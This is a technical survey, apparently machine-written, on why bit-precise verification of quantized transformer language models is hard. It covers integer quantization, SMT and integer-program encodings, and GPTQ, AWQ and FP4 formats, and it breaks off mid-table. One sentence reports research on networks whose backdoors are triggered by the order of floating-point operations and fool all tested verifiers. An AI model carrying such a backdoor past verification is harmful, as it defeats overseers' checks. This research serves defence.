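# Obstacles to bit-precise verification of quantized transformer language models

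## What a quantized transformer computes and what it means to verify it exactly

A transformer language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and scores how well each token in its vocabulary would fit next. To save memory and time, engineers often quantize such a model, storing or computing its numbers as codes of 8 bits or fewer. Bit-precise verification means proving that a network has some property for every input in a set, under the exact arithmetic the hardware performs, including every rounding and overflow. It comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with proving things about programs. Researchers have verified quantized image classifiers of a few hundred neurons this way, but nobody has verified a quantized transformer language model. The question is which parts of a transformer prevent this, and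 whether anyone can repair them.

### From a prompt to the next token

Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, is a typical case. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists its parts, which are standard. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the model's sizes and a version of the whole model that runs only in integers.

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds a row of 5,120 numbers for each of 152,064 vocabulary entries. Each position in the text then has its own row of 5,120 numbers, called the residual stream. This row passes through 64 layers with the same structure, and each layer updates it by adding to its numbers.

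A layer starts with normalization. RMSNorm, the usual kind, divides each number in the row by the row's root mean square and multiplies it by a learned gain γ:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *GatedV* (2026), which describes the same kind of layer, sets it to 10⁻⁶. Each output depends on every number in the row through a square root and a division.

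Three weight matrices then turn the normalized row into queries, keys and values, which the model splits into heads of 128 numbers each. Qwen2.5-32B has 40 query heads, 8 key heads and 8 value heads, so five query heads share each key head. The model rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text, so that word order affects the later computation.

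In attention, each position gathers information from itself and from earlier positions. For each head, the model takes the dot product of the current query with each available key and divides by √128 to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. Another matrix mixes the heads' outputs, and the model adds the result to the residual stream.

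The feed-forward block comes next. After a second RMSNorm, two matrices each widen the row to 27,648 numbers. The model applies the function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) to each number in one result, then multiplies the output by the other result, number by number. A third matrix reduces the product to 5,120 numbers, and a second residual addition ends the layer.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the output and multiplies it by a large matrix to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random, with higher odds for higher logits. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

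### Codes, scales and accumulators

Quantization replaces a real number x by an integer code

q = round(x/s)

where the scale s is the real value of one step. Multiplying back gives s·q, which differs from x by at most half a step. Codes also have a limited range, often −127 to 127 for 8 bits, and a value beyond the range gets the code at its nearest end. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, describe the trade: a larger step clips fewer values and rounds all of them more coarsely.

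Nearly all the computation in a transformer consists of dot products. A small example uses four activations (numbers that the network computes from its input) with a scale of 0.02, and four stored weights with a scale of 0.005.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.517 | −1.304 | 0.885 | 0.071 |
| Its code | 26 | −65 | 44 | 4 |
| Weight | 0.312 | 0.148 | −0.401 | 0.254 |
| Its code | 62 | 30 | −80 | 51 |
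| Product of codes | 1,612 | −1,950 | −3,520 | 204 |

The hardware adds the products in a wide register, the accumulator, and gets −3,654. Each unit in the accumulator represents 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, so the sum represents −0.3654. The same dot product in real numbers is −0.3685.

The accumulator must be requantized before the next layer, which takes 8-bit codes. *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* (2026) gives two reasons, that the accumulator is too wide and that its scale is wrong. If the next layer uses a scale of 0.01, the hardware has to multiply −3,654 by 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, which gives −36.54, and round to −37. This multiplication can also be done with integers. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, write the multiplier as a fraction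 between one half and one times a power of two, here 0.64 × 2⁻⁶. The fraction becomes a 32-bit integer and the power of two becomes a shift, so the network runs without floating-point numbers.

The result depends on the rounding rule and the width of the accumulator. Rounding to the nearest integer gives −37, but truncation toward zero gives −36. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) defines networks that truncate. Three products of 127 × 127 overflow a signed 16-bit accumulator. A 32-bit accumulator is safe for Qwen2.5-32B, because the model's longest dot product against stored weights has 27,648 terms, and Solberg calculates that even 2¹⁵ products of that size sum to less than 2²⁹.

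The choice of scale limits which values the codes can represent. At a scale of 0.02, an activation of 4.0 would need the code 200, but the largest code is 127, so the activation is stored as 2.54. Engineers can fix a scale before deployment from values seen in training or on sample data (a static scale), or have the program compute one from the data during the run (a dynamic scale). They can also choose whether a whole matrix, one column, or a short group of weights shares a scale. Nagel and colleagues point out that with small groups, a single accumulator has to handle sums whose parts have different scales.

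A whole transformer can run this way. In Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the residual stream consists of 24-bit integers, the weight matrices and their inputs are 8-bit codes, and fixed tables supply the exponentials, reciprocals and SiLU. Every bit of this model's output therefore has an exact integer definition.

### A claim about every input

A verification problem consists of a function F, a set of inputs X and a property P, and the goal is to prove that F(x) has property P for every x in X. In the standard example, F is an image classifier, X is the set of images in which each pixel differs only slightly from a given photograph, and P is that the label is the same as the photograph's.

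Suppose each of the four activation codes in the dot product can stay the same or move one step up or down, and we want to verify that the output code is always negative. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, few enough to run them all, but bounding the accumulator is quicker. It can move by at most 62 + 30 + 80 + 51 = 223, so it stays between −3,877 and −3,431. The output code therefore stays between −39 and −34, and the property holds. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 image can change in the same way, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, about 10³⁷⁴, which is too many to run.

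Bounding of this sort is the simplest relaxation. It replaces an operation with simpler bounds that contain all its possible results. A relaxation can be too loose. If the bounds record only that u and v each lie between 0 and 10, they imply only that u − v lies between −10 and 10, even in a network where u and v are always equal. In the usual terms, given by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) in *No Soundness in the Real World*, a verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property and complete if it certifies every true one. Careful bounding is sound, but it is not complete because loose bounds can prevent it from certifying a true property.

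Complete methods search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output lacks property P. If the search proves that no such x exists, the property holds. Most of these searches use one of two kinds of tool.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. The formula may involve integers, real numbers or bit-vectors, which are fixed-width strings of bits with the same addition, multiplication and shifts as the hardware. A formula over bit-vectors can therefore represent exactly what a quantized neuron does. Giacobbe and colleagues verified networks in this way.

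An integer linear program, or ILP, is a set of linear constraints over integer variables, which a researcher hands to an optimizer. Rounding fits into this form quite well. In the worked example the output code y is the accumulator A divided by 100 and rounded, which is the same as

100y ≤ A + 50 ≤ 100y + 99

and for A = −3,654 the only integer y that fits is −37. The constraints stay linear because A is a sum of unknown activations times known weights.

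Both approaches are sound and complete if the encoding is exact and the solver is correct. However, Szász and colleagues warn that the solvers may include heuristics that break soundness.

### Testing, idealized networks and single runs

People also use "verification" for several things that are weaker than exact verification or different from it. With language models, this confusion does some harm because impressive results exist for those other things.

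Hardware engineers often use "verification" to mean very thorough testing. Shashank (2026), in *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)*, describes an 8-bit transformer chip design in which each operation has one specified integer result. In one trial, the simulated chip translated ten proverbs with a small pretrained model. It executed 70,320 operations, and all 37.9 MB of compared output matched a software copy of the specification byte for byte. This is strong evidence that the design follows its specification, but it doesn't show what the model would do with other inputs. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, use the term "static" verification for verification that covers all inputs, which distinguishes it from testing.

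A second source of confusion is the idealized network. Researchers usually define architectures in real arithmetic. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), for example, defines normalization and SiLU over the real numbers and deals with rounding elsewhere. Most neural network verifiers prove properties of that real-valued function, and the proofs do not carry over to the quantized one. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network computes max(0, 2a − 3b) + max(0, a + 4b), and the safety property is that the output never falls below 2.7. At a = 0.749 and b = 0.498, the real-valued output is 2.745, which satisfies the property. With six fractional bits, the inputs are truncated to 47/64 and 31/64, and this alone lowers the output to about 2.69, violating the property.

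Verifying a more precise version of a network does not guarantee that the quantized version is robust. Giacobbe and colleagues constructed a network that resists every attack in a given range when it runs with one or three fractional bits, but not when it runs with two.

The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluates to 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 evaluates to 1. Szász and colleagues exploited this to build networks with backdoors that are triggered only by a particular order or precision of operations. Every verifier they tested failed to give correct bounds for the deployed network. Integer sums give the same bits in any order as long as nothing overflows.

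The third case matters most for language models because it has been demonstrated on large ones. Solberg's system produces a cryptographic proof that a committed set of weights generated a stated reply from a stated prompt, bit for bit. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, gets evidence about a run by repeating it. He split a model of 107 billion parameters across three machines and obtained exactly the same bits as on a single machine.

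Both results establish that F(x₀) = y₀ for a single prompt x₀ that somebody sent. A verifier in the sense used here has to prove a property of F(x) for every x in X, including prompts that nobody has sent. A proof of inference can be just as valid for a harmful reply as for a harmless one. The existence of such proofs for models with 32 billion parameters therefore doesn't suggest that all-input verification is close at that size.

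### What exact verification needs

Small quantized classifiers satisfy six conditions that exact verification relies on. A transformer puts every one of them under strain.

1. There is one fixed integer function to verify. Dropping floating point does not achieve this by itself. Karim lists what else a designer has to pin down: the width of every integer, the behavior on overflow, the rounding rule, the order of shifts and sums, and the execution schedule. Ordinary floating-point inference fails the condition outright, since its results change with the GPU program and even, as Solberg notes, with the shape of the batch in which a request happens to run.

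2. The scales are static. A dynamic scale usually depends on the largest value in a row or matrix, so every code comes to depend on numbers other than its own.

3. The non-linear steps are simple enough to encode. The classifiers use max(0, x), sometimes with a cap, which takes a solver one or two case distinctions. RMSNorm, softmax and SiLU involve roots, divisions and exponentials.

4. Every product has a constant weight as one of its factors. In attention, queries multiply keys and softmax weights multiply values, and all of these depend on the prompt. The gate in the feed-forward block has the same trouble. Products of this kind are called bilinear terms, and an integer linear program has no direct way to express them.

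5. Somebody can state the property, and the set of inputs is manageable. "The same label under small changes to the pixels" has no obvious counterpart for a prompt made of discrete tokens and a reply that takes hundreds of passes through the model.

6. The network is small enough for the solver. The feed-forward block in a single layer of Qwen2.5-32B has about 425 million weights, and there are 64 such layers.

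## What exact verification can do for small quantized networks

A typical network in this field takes as input a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 such images. Giacobbe and colleagues used one with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and ten output neurons, one to score each digit. They give its size as 890 neurons, but 784 of these are the pixels of the image, so only 106 compute anything. Each of the 106 multiplies its inputs by constant weights, adds the products, rescales the sum, rounds it and clips it. A verifier can therefore encode one such neuron and reuse the encoding for the others.

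### One neuron in two encodings

*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and weights 9 and −20. The neuron divides the weighted sum by 16, rounds to the nearest integer and clips the result to the range of a 6-bit code, 0 to 63. For the inputs 10 and 2, the sum is 90 − 40 = 50, and 50/16 = 3.125, so the output is 3. If each input can differ from these values by up to 4, x₁ lies between 6 and 14, and x₂ between 0 and 6, because input codes cannot be negative.

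For an SMT solver, the neuron becomes three constraints on bit-vectors:

S = 9·x₁ − 20·x₂ + 8

r = S >> 4

y = 0 if r < 0, 63 if r > 63, and r otherwise

The operation >> 4 moves the bits four places to the right, which divides by 16 and rounds down. Adding 8 beforehand makes it round to the nearest integer instead. A program would run these lines from top to bottom, but a solver can work in any direction, for instance by fixing a value of y and looking for inputs that produce it.

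Giacobbe and colleagues leave out the 8 because their networks truncate. However, their definition rounds toward zero, while the shift in their formula rounds down. The results agree for positive sums, but a sum of −10 gives 0 under the definition and −1 under the shift, and this difference can reach the output if a positive bias is added afterwards. A proof holds for the rule in the formula, so someone has to check that the hardware rounds the same way.

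To verify a whole classifier, the researcher writes these constraints for every neuron, adds the allowed range of every pixel, and requires that some wrong digit score higher than the right one, which is the opposite of the property being verified. Any assignment that satisfies all these constraints contains a counterexample, an actual image that the network gets wrong.

The integer linear program needs a different trick, because "if" is not a linear constraint. Zhang and colleagues add a switch for each possible output, v₀ to v₆₃, which can be 0 or 1. With z = (9·x₁ − 20·x₂)/16 and M a huge constant, the neuron becomes

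v₀ + v₁ + … + v₆₃ = 1

y = 0·v₀ + 1·v₁ + … + 63·v₆₃

z < 0.5·v₀ + 1.5·v₁ + … + 62.5·v₆₂ + M·v₆₃

z ≥ −M·v₀ + 0.5·v₁ + 1.5·v₂ + … + 62.5·v₆₃

Exactly one switch is on. If it is v₃, then y = 3 and z must lie between 2.5 and 3.5, so it rounds to 3. The constant M handles clipping by letting v₀ allow any z below 0.5, however negative, and v₆₃ allow any z from 62.5 up. Zhang and colleagues use the optimizer Gurobi, which does not support strict inequalities. Because the inputs are integers, z moves in steps of 1/16, so Zhang and colleagues can add a positive constant smaller than 1/16 to the left side and use "at most" instead of "less than" without losing exactness.

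Rounding alone would need only a pair of inequalities like the one in the previous section. Handling rounding and clipping together with the switches requires four constraints per neuron and, for an 8-bit output, 256 switches.

Most of these switches are unnecessary. With x₁ between 6 and 14 and x₂ between 0 and 6, the weighted sum is at least 54 − 120 = −66 and at most 126, so y can only take the nine values from 0 to 8, and the other 55 switches can be removed. This bounding, called interval analysis, also shortens the SMT version, which no longer needs the cap at 63 because y cannot reach it. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, use such bounds to narrow the bit-vectors as well. The usual worst-case rule would give S 14 bits, but S ranges only from −58 to 134, which fits in 9.

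### What a proof about the real-valued network misses

The hand-built network in the previous section is safe with one or three fractional bits but not with two because of ordinary rounding. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three, so adding precision first lowers the rounded value and then raises it. If a decision boundary lies between those values, the label changes too.

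Giacobbe and colleagues also measured how often this happens in a trained network. They took 300 MNIST test images and let every pixel change by one grey level out of 256, or by two for the last hundred images. They compared exact results for the quantized network with those of Reluplex, a verifier for real-valued networks. Every method finished in time on 244 of the images.

| Bits | Real-valued network robust, quantized network not | Quantized network robust, real-valued network not |
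|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the 25% is probably loss of accuracy, since at 6 bits the network labels only 73.4% of these images correctly even when they are unmodified. The rows for 8 bits and above are more informative because accuracy there is close to the original's. A small disagreement remains, and it goes in both directions. Some images were safe at 7 bits and unsafe at 9 and 10.

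Searching for counterexamples without a solver can miss some. A standard gradient-based search missed about 10% of the vulnerable images at 7 bits but none at 10 bits.

Their last experiment concerns a property other than robustness. They trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores from a few personal features, and asked how far the prediction could differ between two students who were identical except for gender. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each student, and they raised the allowed gap until the solver proved that no pair exceeded it. The largest gap was 22 points at 6 bits, 17 at 7 bits, and 15 at 9 and 10 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so testing accuracy would not have revealed the change. The guarantee covers every such pair of students, whereas a robustness proof covers only inputs near one image. The input set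 is also much smaller, since each student has only a few discrete features, while each image has 784 pixels.

### How far the solvers get

The first obstacle was the long sum inside each neuron. The sum is a chain of up to 784 additions when written in the order hardware performs them, and with this layout the solver Boolector reached its 16-hour time limit on every instance above 6 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues regrouped the chain as a balanced tree, which adds neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those results, and so on. This cut the median time at 6 bits from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. The median was 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. Three other solvers, Z3, CVC4 and Yices2, failed even on the 6-bit network.

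The regrouping would not be legitimate for a floating-point network, where the order of the additions matters.

They then tried a convolutional network, in which small filters slide across the image. It had 2,238 neurons and classified 98.56% of test images correctly. At 6 bits, they proved robustness for 99% of the tested images, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every instance timed out.

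Henzinger and colleagues kept the bit-vector approach and made the formulas smaller. They removed clipping branches that interval analysis had ruled out, narrowed the bit-vectors, and reused multiplications. For example, once the formula contains 3·x, a single shift gives 6·x. On a 6-bit MNIST classifier, the share of solved instances rose from 92.9% to 100% at radius 1 (each pixel can change by one grey level), from 20.2% to 94.9% at radius 2, and from 1% to 55.7% at radius 4. The median time for the solved instances dropped from 2,798 seconds to 5 seconds.

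Nearly all of this improvement came from knowing the bounds, which left fewer cases to consider. The full method solved 318 of 391 instances, compared with 107 without interval analysis and 88 without the removal of dead branches. Simpler arithmetic hardly mattered, since dropping either the narrower bit-vectors or the reused multiplications reduced the number solved by only two or three.

QVIP, the integer linear program, outperformed the SMT tool of Henzinger and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 6-bit networks, running each on a single thread with two hours per instance. Each cell of the table gives the share of instances solved by the SMT tool, then the share solved by QVIP.

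| Hidden neurons, dataset | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, MNIST | 100% / 100% | 93.9% / 100% | 72.9% / 100% | 54.6% / 100% |
| 100, MNIST | 83.7% / 100% | 22% / 97% | 4.2% / 94.8% | 0% / 80.8% |
| 64 + 32, MNIST | 42% / 98% | 6.1% / 85.7% | 0% / 43.8% | 0% / 20.4% |
| 64, Fashion-MNIST | 87.4% / 100% | 81.1% / 100% | 60.4% / 100% | 40.9% / 97.7% |

Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing in the same format as MNIST. On instances that both tools solved, QVIP was often more than a hundred times faster. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else operations in the bit-vector formulas slow down the SMT solver.

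Henzinger and colleagues describe their network as having hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, but Zhang and colleagues, who took a network from the published benchmark, list a single hidden layer of 64. The earlier results fit a single layer much better, because the table shows that the same SMT tool solved only 42% of the radius-1 instances on a network with both layers.

Adding layers makes verification harder even for QVIP. At radius 4, widening the hidden layer from 64 to 100 neurons lowered its share from 100% to 80.8%, while adding a second layer of 32 neurons lowered it to 20.4%. Each result comes from a single network, so the exact percentages are weak evidence, but the drop with the second layer is large for so few added neurons.

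Verification can be hardest at intermediate radii, where inputs are close to the line between robust and non-robust. On the 6-bit network with two hidden layers, QVIP with 28 threads solved 95.9% of instances at radius 2, 4% at radius 6, and 74.5% at radius 30. Small radii are easy because the network is robust and the bounds are tight, and large radii are easy because counterexamples are plentiful. On the 6-bit network with 64 hidden neurons, none of 100 sampled images was robust at radius 30, so solving an instance there meant finding a counterexample.

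More bits can make a network easier to verify. QVIP solved every instance on the 10-bit version of the two-layer network, at radii up to 30, but in Giacobbe and colleagues' experiments, solving time roughly doubled with each added bit. Training probably accounts for some of this difference. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks with quantization in place, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues quantized a finished network. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the versions with more bits were more robust, which keeps more images away from the hard region.

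Because each run gives a definite answer, Zhang and colleagues could also search for the largest radius at which an image is safe. They found it for 68 of 100 images on a 6-bit network, in about 17 minutes each, and for 59 of 100 on a 4-bit network. The largest safe radius averaged 9 at 6 bits and 5 at 4 bits.

Sena and colleagues verify the network's source code instead of a mathematical description of it. They write the input range as an assumption in the code and the property as an assertion, then use software verification tools to search for a run that breaks the assertion. One advantage is that the code specifies the rounding rule. They also replace curved functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), with lookup tables, so their method is not limited to max(0, x). The proof is exact for a deployed network that uses the same table. Their 52 test cases cover image classification and general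 machine learning tasks, and verifying networks with hundreds of neurons took less than an hour. They report that the number of non-linear functions affected verification time more than the architecture did.

### Guarantees for every input and for faulty memory

A deployed classifier will see images far from any that a robustness proof covers. In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) consider all possible inputs. They use their system, CoMPAQt, to prove when a quantized classifier chooses the same class as its floating-point original.

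For each class c, CoMPAQt computes an upper bound on the quantized network's lead (the score of c minus the next-highest score) when it chooses c but the original network doesn't. If the quantized network chooses c for a new input with a lead above this bound, the original must also choose c. Otherwise, the system reruns the input at a higher precision, using the original network as a last resort.

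CoMPAQt gives up exactness to achieve this. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen calculate that an exact encoding of a b-bit neuron requires b + 2 yes-or-no variables, or 10 at 8 bits, while a floating-point neuron with max(0, x) requires one. They therefore replace the staircase of rounded values with a sloping band that extends half a step to either side. The band contains every correct output, but also many impossible ones. This makes the method sound but not complete. The bound may be larger than necessary, in which case the system reruns inputs that were fine. The encoding also treats the sums and biases as unquantized real numbers, so it is not strictly bit-precise.

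Low precision makes the guarantee weak. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound guaranteed agreement between the quantized network and the original for only 14% of test images at 8 bits, compared with 91% at 12 bits and 99.4% at 16 bits. The 8-bit network actually agreed with the original on 98.7% of the test images, so the bound failed to certify most of the cases where the two agreed.

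Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tried an exact encoding on a network that predicts credit defaults. At 16 bits, it reached a bound of 5.54 within the 90-minute limit, while the full system reached 0.23 in under 30 minutes. Most of the improvement came from extra constraints that tie each quantized neuron to its floating-point counterpart, rather than from loosening the rounding. With those constraints and exact rounding, the solver also reached 0.23, but it needed nearly the full 90 minutes.

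Their most practical test used small networks that steer one aircraft away from another. Over 10,000 simulated encounters, the corrected networks produced the same flight paths as the floating-point originals. The plain 8-bit networks deviated from those paths by an average of 72,104 feet, or more than 13 miles.

Memory faults change the network rather than its input. Flipping a single bit can turn an 8-bit weight of 85 into −43. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) verify that a property such as "the same label for every image in this region" survives all bit flips within set limits on how many parameters are affected (one by default) and how many bits flip in each. Their tool, BFAVerifier, first propagates bounds through the network while letting the faulty parameter vary. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property,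 it passes an equivalent mixed-integer program to an optimizer.

They tested it on networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and weights of 4 to 8 bits. The largest is more than twice the size of the convolutional network that Giacobbe and colleagues verified, but the result does not extend bit-precise verification to larger networks, because only the stored parameters are quantized. The program converts them back to real values and computes in floating point, so the verifier has no rounding of activations to track. The largest network is also still small compared with a language model, since the residual stream of Qwen2.5-32B has 5,120 values for each token.

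### What the encodings rely on

The sum 9·x₁ − 20·x₂ is linear because training has fixed the 9 and the −20. If the −20 were another activation, its product with x₂ would be bilinear and would no longer fit an integer linear program. A bit-vector solver would accept the product, but it would have to handle a full multiplication, whereas 20·x₂ is just 16·x₂ + 4·x₂, two shifts and an addition. The ordinary bounding rules no longer suffice as soon as one weight can vary, so Zhang, Huang and their colleagues had to design new ones for BFAVerifier.

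The shift in r = S >> 4 always divides by 16. If the scale depended on the input instead, z would have an unknown in its denominator and the rounding inequalities would no longer be linear. Adding the constant 8 before the shift gives the solver and the hardware the same rounding rule.

The switches v₀ to v₆₃ work because y has 64 possible values and depends on a single number, z. The construction in QVIP can express any step function of one number, not only clipping, so it could also encode a table for a sigmoid. It scales badly to functions of several numbers. A general table for two 6-bit inputs would need 4,096 entries, and each output of RMSNorm in Qwen2.5-32B depends on 5,120 inputs.

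The limits 6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 14 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 6 reduced those 64 switches to nine. This works when the inputs lie in a narrow range around one example and only a layer or two separates them from the output. Clipping also helps because, as Henzinger and colleagues point out, it gives every neuron a hard upper limit, which stops the error in the bounds from growing indefinitely. The residual stream in Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B is 24 bits wide, allowing almost 17 million values.

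Finally, the property's negation has to be short enough to write down. For a digit classifier, the negation is that at least one of the nine other scores is higher than the correct digit's score, which the solver can check after a single pass through the network.

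## Whether a GPTQ or AWQ model computes an integer function

The encodings for small classifiers start from a known integer formula for each neuron. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods for compressing language models, store most of a model's weights as 4-bit integer codes. At run time, a program converts these codes back into floating-point numbers, and the result depends on the order in which the hardware does its additions. As people normally run them, these models therefore fail the first condition for exact verification, which is that the model computes one fixed integer function. This can be fixed, and a few projects already run language models that meet the condition.

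### How the two methods choose the codes

GPTQ and AWQ both compress an already trained model. They leave the activations in 16-bit floating point because the weights account for most of the data the hardware moves while generating text.

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, quantize one weight matrix W at a time. They run 128 passages of sample text through the model, collect the matrix's inputs X, and look for a quantized matrix Ŵ that minimizes

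‖WX − ŴX‖²

This measures the error in the matrix's output, so individual weights may move away from their original values if the output stays close. GPTQ rounds the first column of W, adjusts all the later columns to compensate for the error, and moves on to the next column. The size of each adjustment comes from H = 2XXᵀ, the matrix of second derivatives of the error, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. If rounding turns a weight w into ŵ, the weights that are still unrounded change by

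δ = −(w − ŵ) / [H⁻¹]₍qq₎ · (H⁻¹)₍:,q₎

where q is the column of w.

For example, a row might have weights 2.4 and 1.4, a step size of 1, and two inputs that are nearly always equal. Plain rounding gives 2 and 1, so when both inputs are 1, the output drops from 3.8 to 3, an error of 0.8. GPTQ rounds 2.4 to 2, adds the lost 0.4 to the second weight, and rounds the resulting 1.8 to 2. The output is then 4, an error of 0.2.

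An earlier method picked the least damaging weight to round next, separately for each row. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works about as well on large layers. All rows can then share the same sequence of inverse matrices, which GPTQ computes in advance with a Cholesky decomposition to avoid numerical errors. With these changes, GPTQ quantized a model with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one GPU. At 4 bits, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 8.34 to 8.37, whereas plain rounding raised it to 10.54.

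Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *AWQ* that most of the loss in accuracy comes from quantizing a small fraction of the weights, and that they could identify these weights from the activations. Quantizing a model with 6.7 billion parameters to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weight channels with the largest activations in 16 bits lowered it to 11.39, but keeping the 1% with the largest weights lowered it only to 22.37.

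Hardware handles such a mixture badly, so AWQ protects the important channels by rescaling them. It multiplies a channel's weights by a factor s greater than 1 and divides the matching activation by s, which leaves the product unchanged. A weight's typical rounding error depends on the step size Δ, which depends on the largest weight in the group. As long as the rescaled weight does not become the largest, Δ stays the same, and dividing the activation by s also divides the effect of the rounding error by s. A factor of 2 on the important channels lowered the perplexity to 11.92. A factor of 4 was slightly worse, at 12.36, because it enlarged Δ for 21.2% of the channels, which increased the rounding error of the other weights in the affected groups.

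AWQ therefore searches for a compromise. It sets each channel's factor s to the average size of that channel's activations, raised to a power α. It tries values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the smallest output error. The program can usually fold the division by s into the preceding operation.

GPTQ and AWQ each produce a file of 4-bit codes, with a scale and sometimes an offset for each group of weights (often 128 weights). These values are fixed before deployment, but the file does not specify how a program should multiply and add.

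### What happens when the model runs

Kernels (programs that run on a GPU) for these models have to convert the codes because, as Lin and colleagues note, the hardware has no instruction that multiplies a 4-bit integer by a 16-bit float. *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025) reports that Marlin, a common kernel, was first built for GPTQ and later extended to AWQ.

Marlin unpacks the codes with a trick that *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes. The kernel writes a code q into the lowest bits of the 16-bit float for 1,024, producing the float for 1,024 + q. Subtracting 1,024 leaves q as a float, with no rounding. It also has to apply the group's scale, multiply by the activations and add up the products in floating point.

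The AWQ software scales each weight before multiplying it by an activation. A kernel can instead multiply the activations by the unscaled codes, sum the products in each group, and scale each sum once. Both methods give the same answer in real arithmetic, but they round different intermediate values, so the same model file can produce different output bits.

Models labelled "4-bit" also contain layers at other precisions. GPTQ left the embeddings and the output layer in 16 bits. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes a 4-bit version of Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Only the weights of these routed experts are 4-bit. The attention projections, the output matrix and the shared experts, which every token uses, remain in 16 bits. A verifier for such a model also needs an exact definition of ordinary 16-bit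 matrix multiplication.

*Beyond Bitwidth* (2026) checks the stored type of every weight because 4-bit and 8-bit models both run through Marlin, so the use of Marlin doesn't reveal the bit width. It also records how the program treats activations, since the name of a format may not reveal whether they are quantized.

### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Newer models often use 4-bit floating-point numbers instead of 4-bit integers. In both common 4-bit floating-point formats, each element is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, and the elements in each short block share a scale. *ReQAT* (2026) describes how the two formats differ.

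| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Elements per block | 32 | 16 |
| Block scale | a power of two | an 8-bit float with 3 fraction bits |
| Additional scale | none | a 32-bit float for the whole matrix |

4-bit floats with block scales have hardware support that 4-bit integers have partly lost. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs of 2020 had fast circuits for multiplying 4-bit integers, that its later Hopper GPUs did not, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's CDNA4 chips multiply 4-bit floats and apply the block scales in hardware.

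In September 2025, *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reported that little was known about the formats' accuracy on real models. It found that large models kept up to 98–99% of their 16-bit accuracy. By November 2026, developers were releasing large models in NVFP4. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations. Its developers accepted a 0.74-point drop in its average score on three benchmarks in exchange for faster arithmetic.

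Mixed precision is common here too. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) compares two public NVFP4 versions of a 27-billion-parameter model. Both use NVFP4 only in the feed-forward blocks and use 8-bit floats in attention.

MXFP4 and NVFP4 replace the integer codes of GPTQ and AWQ with 4-bit floats, but they still use a different scale for each block of a row, which makes the model's function hard to define exactly.

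### A dot product with two groups

The following dot product has two groups of two weights, each with its own scale. For simplicity, the activations are whole numbers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
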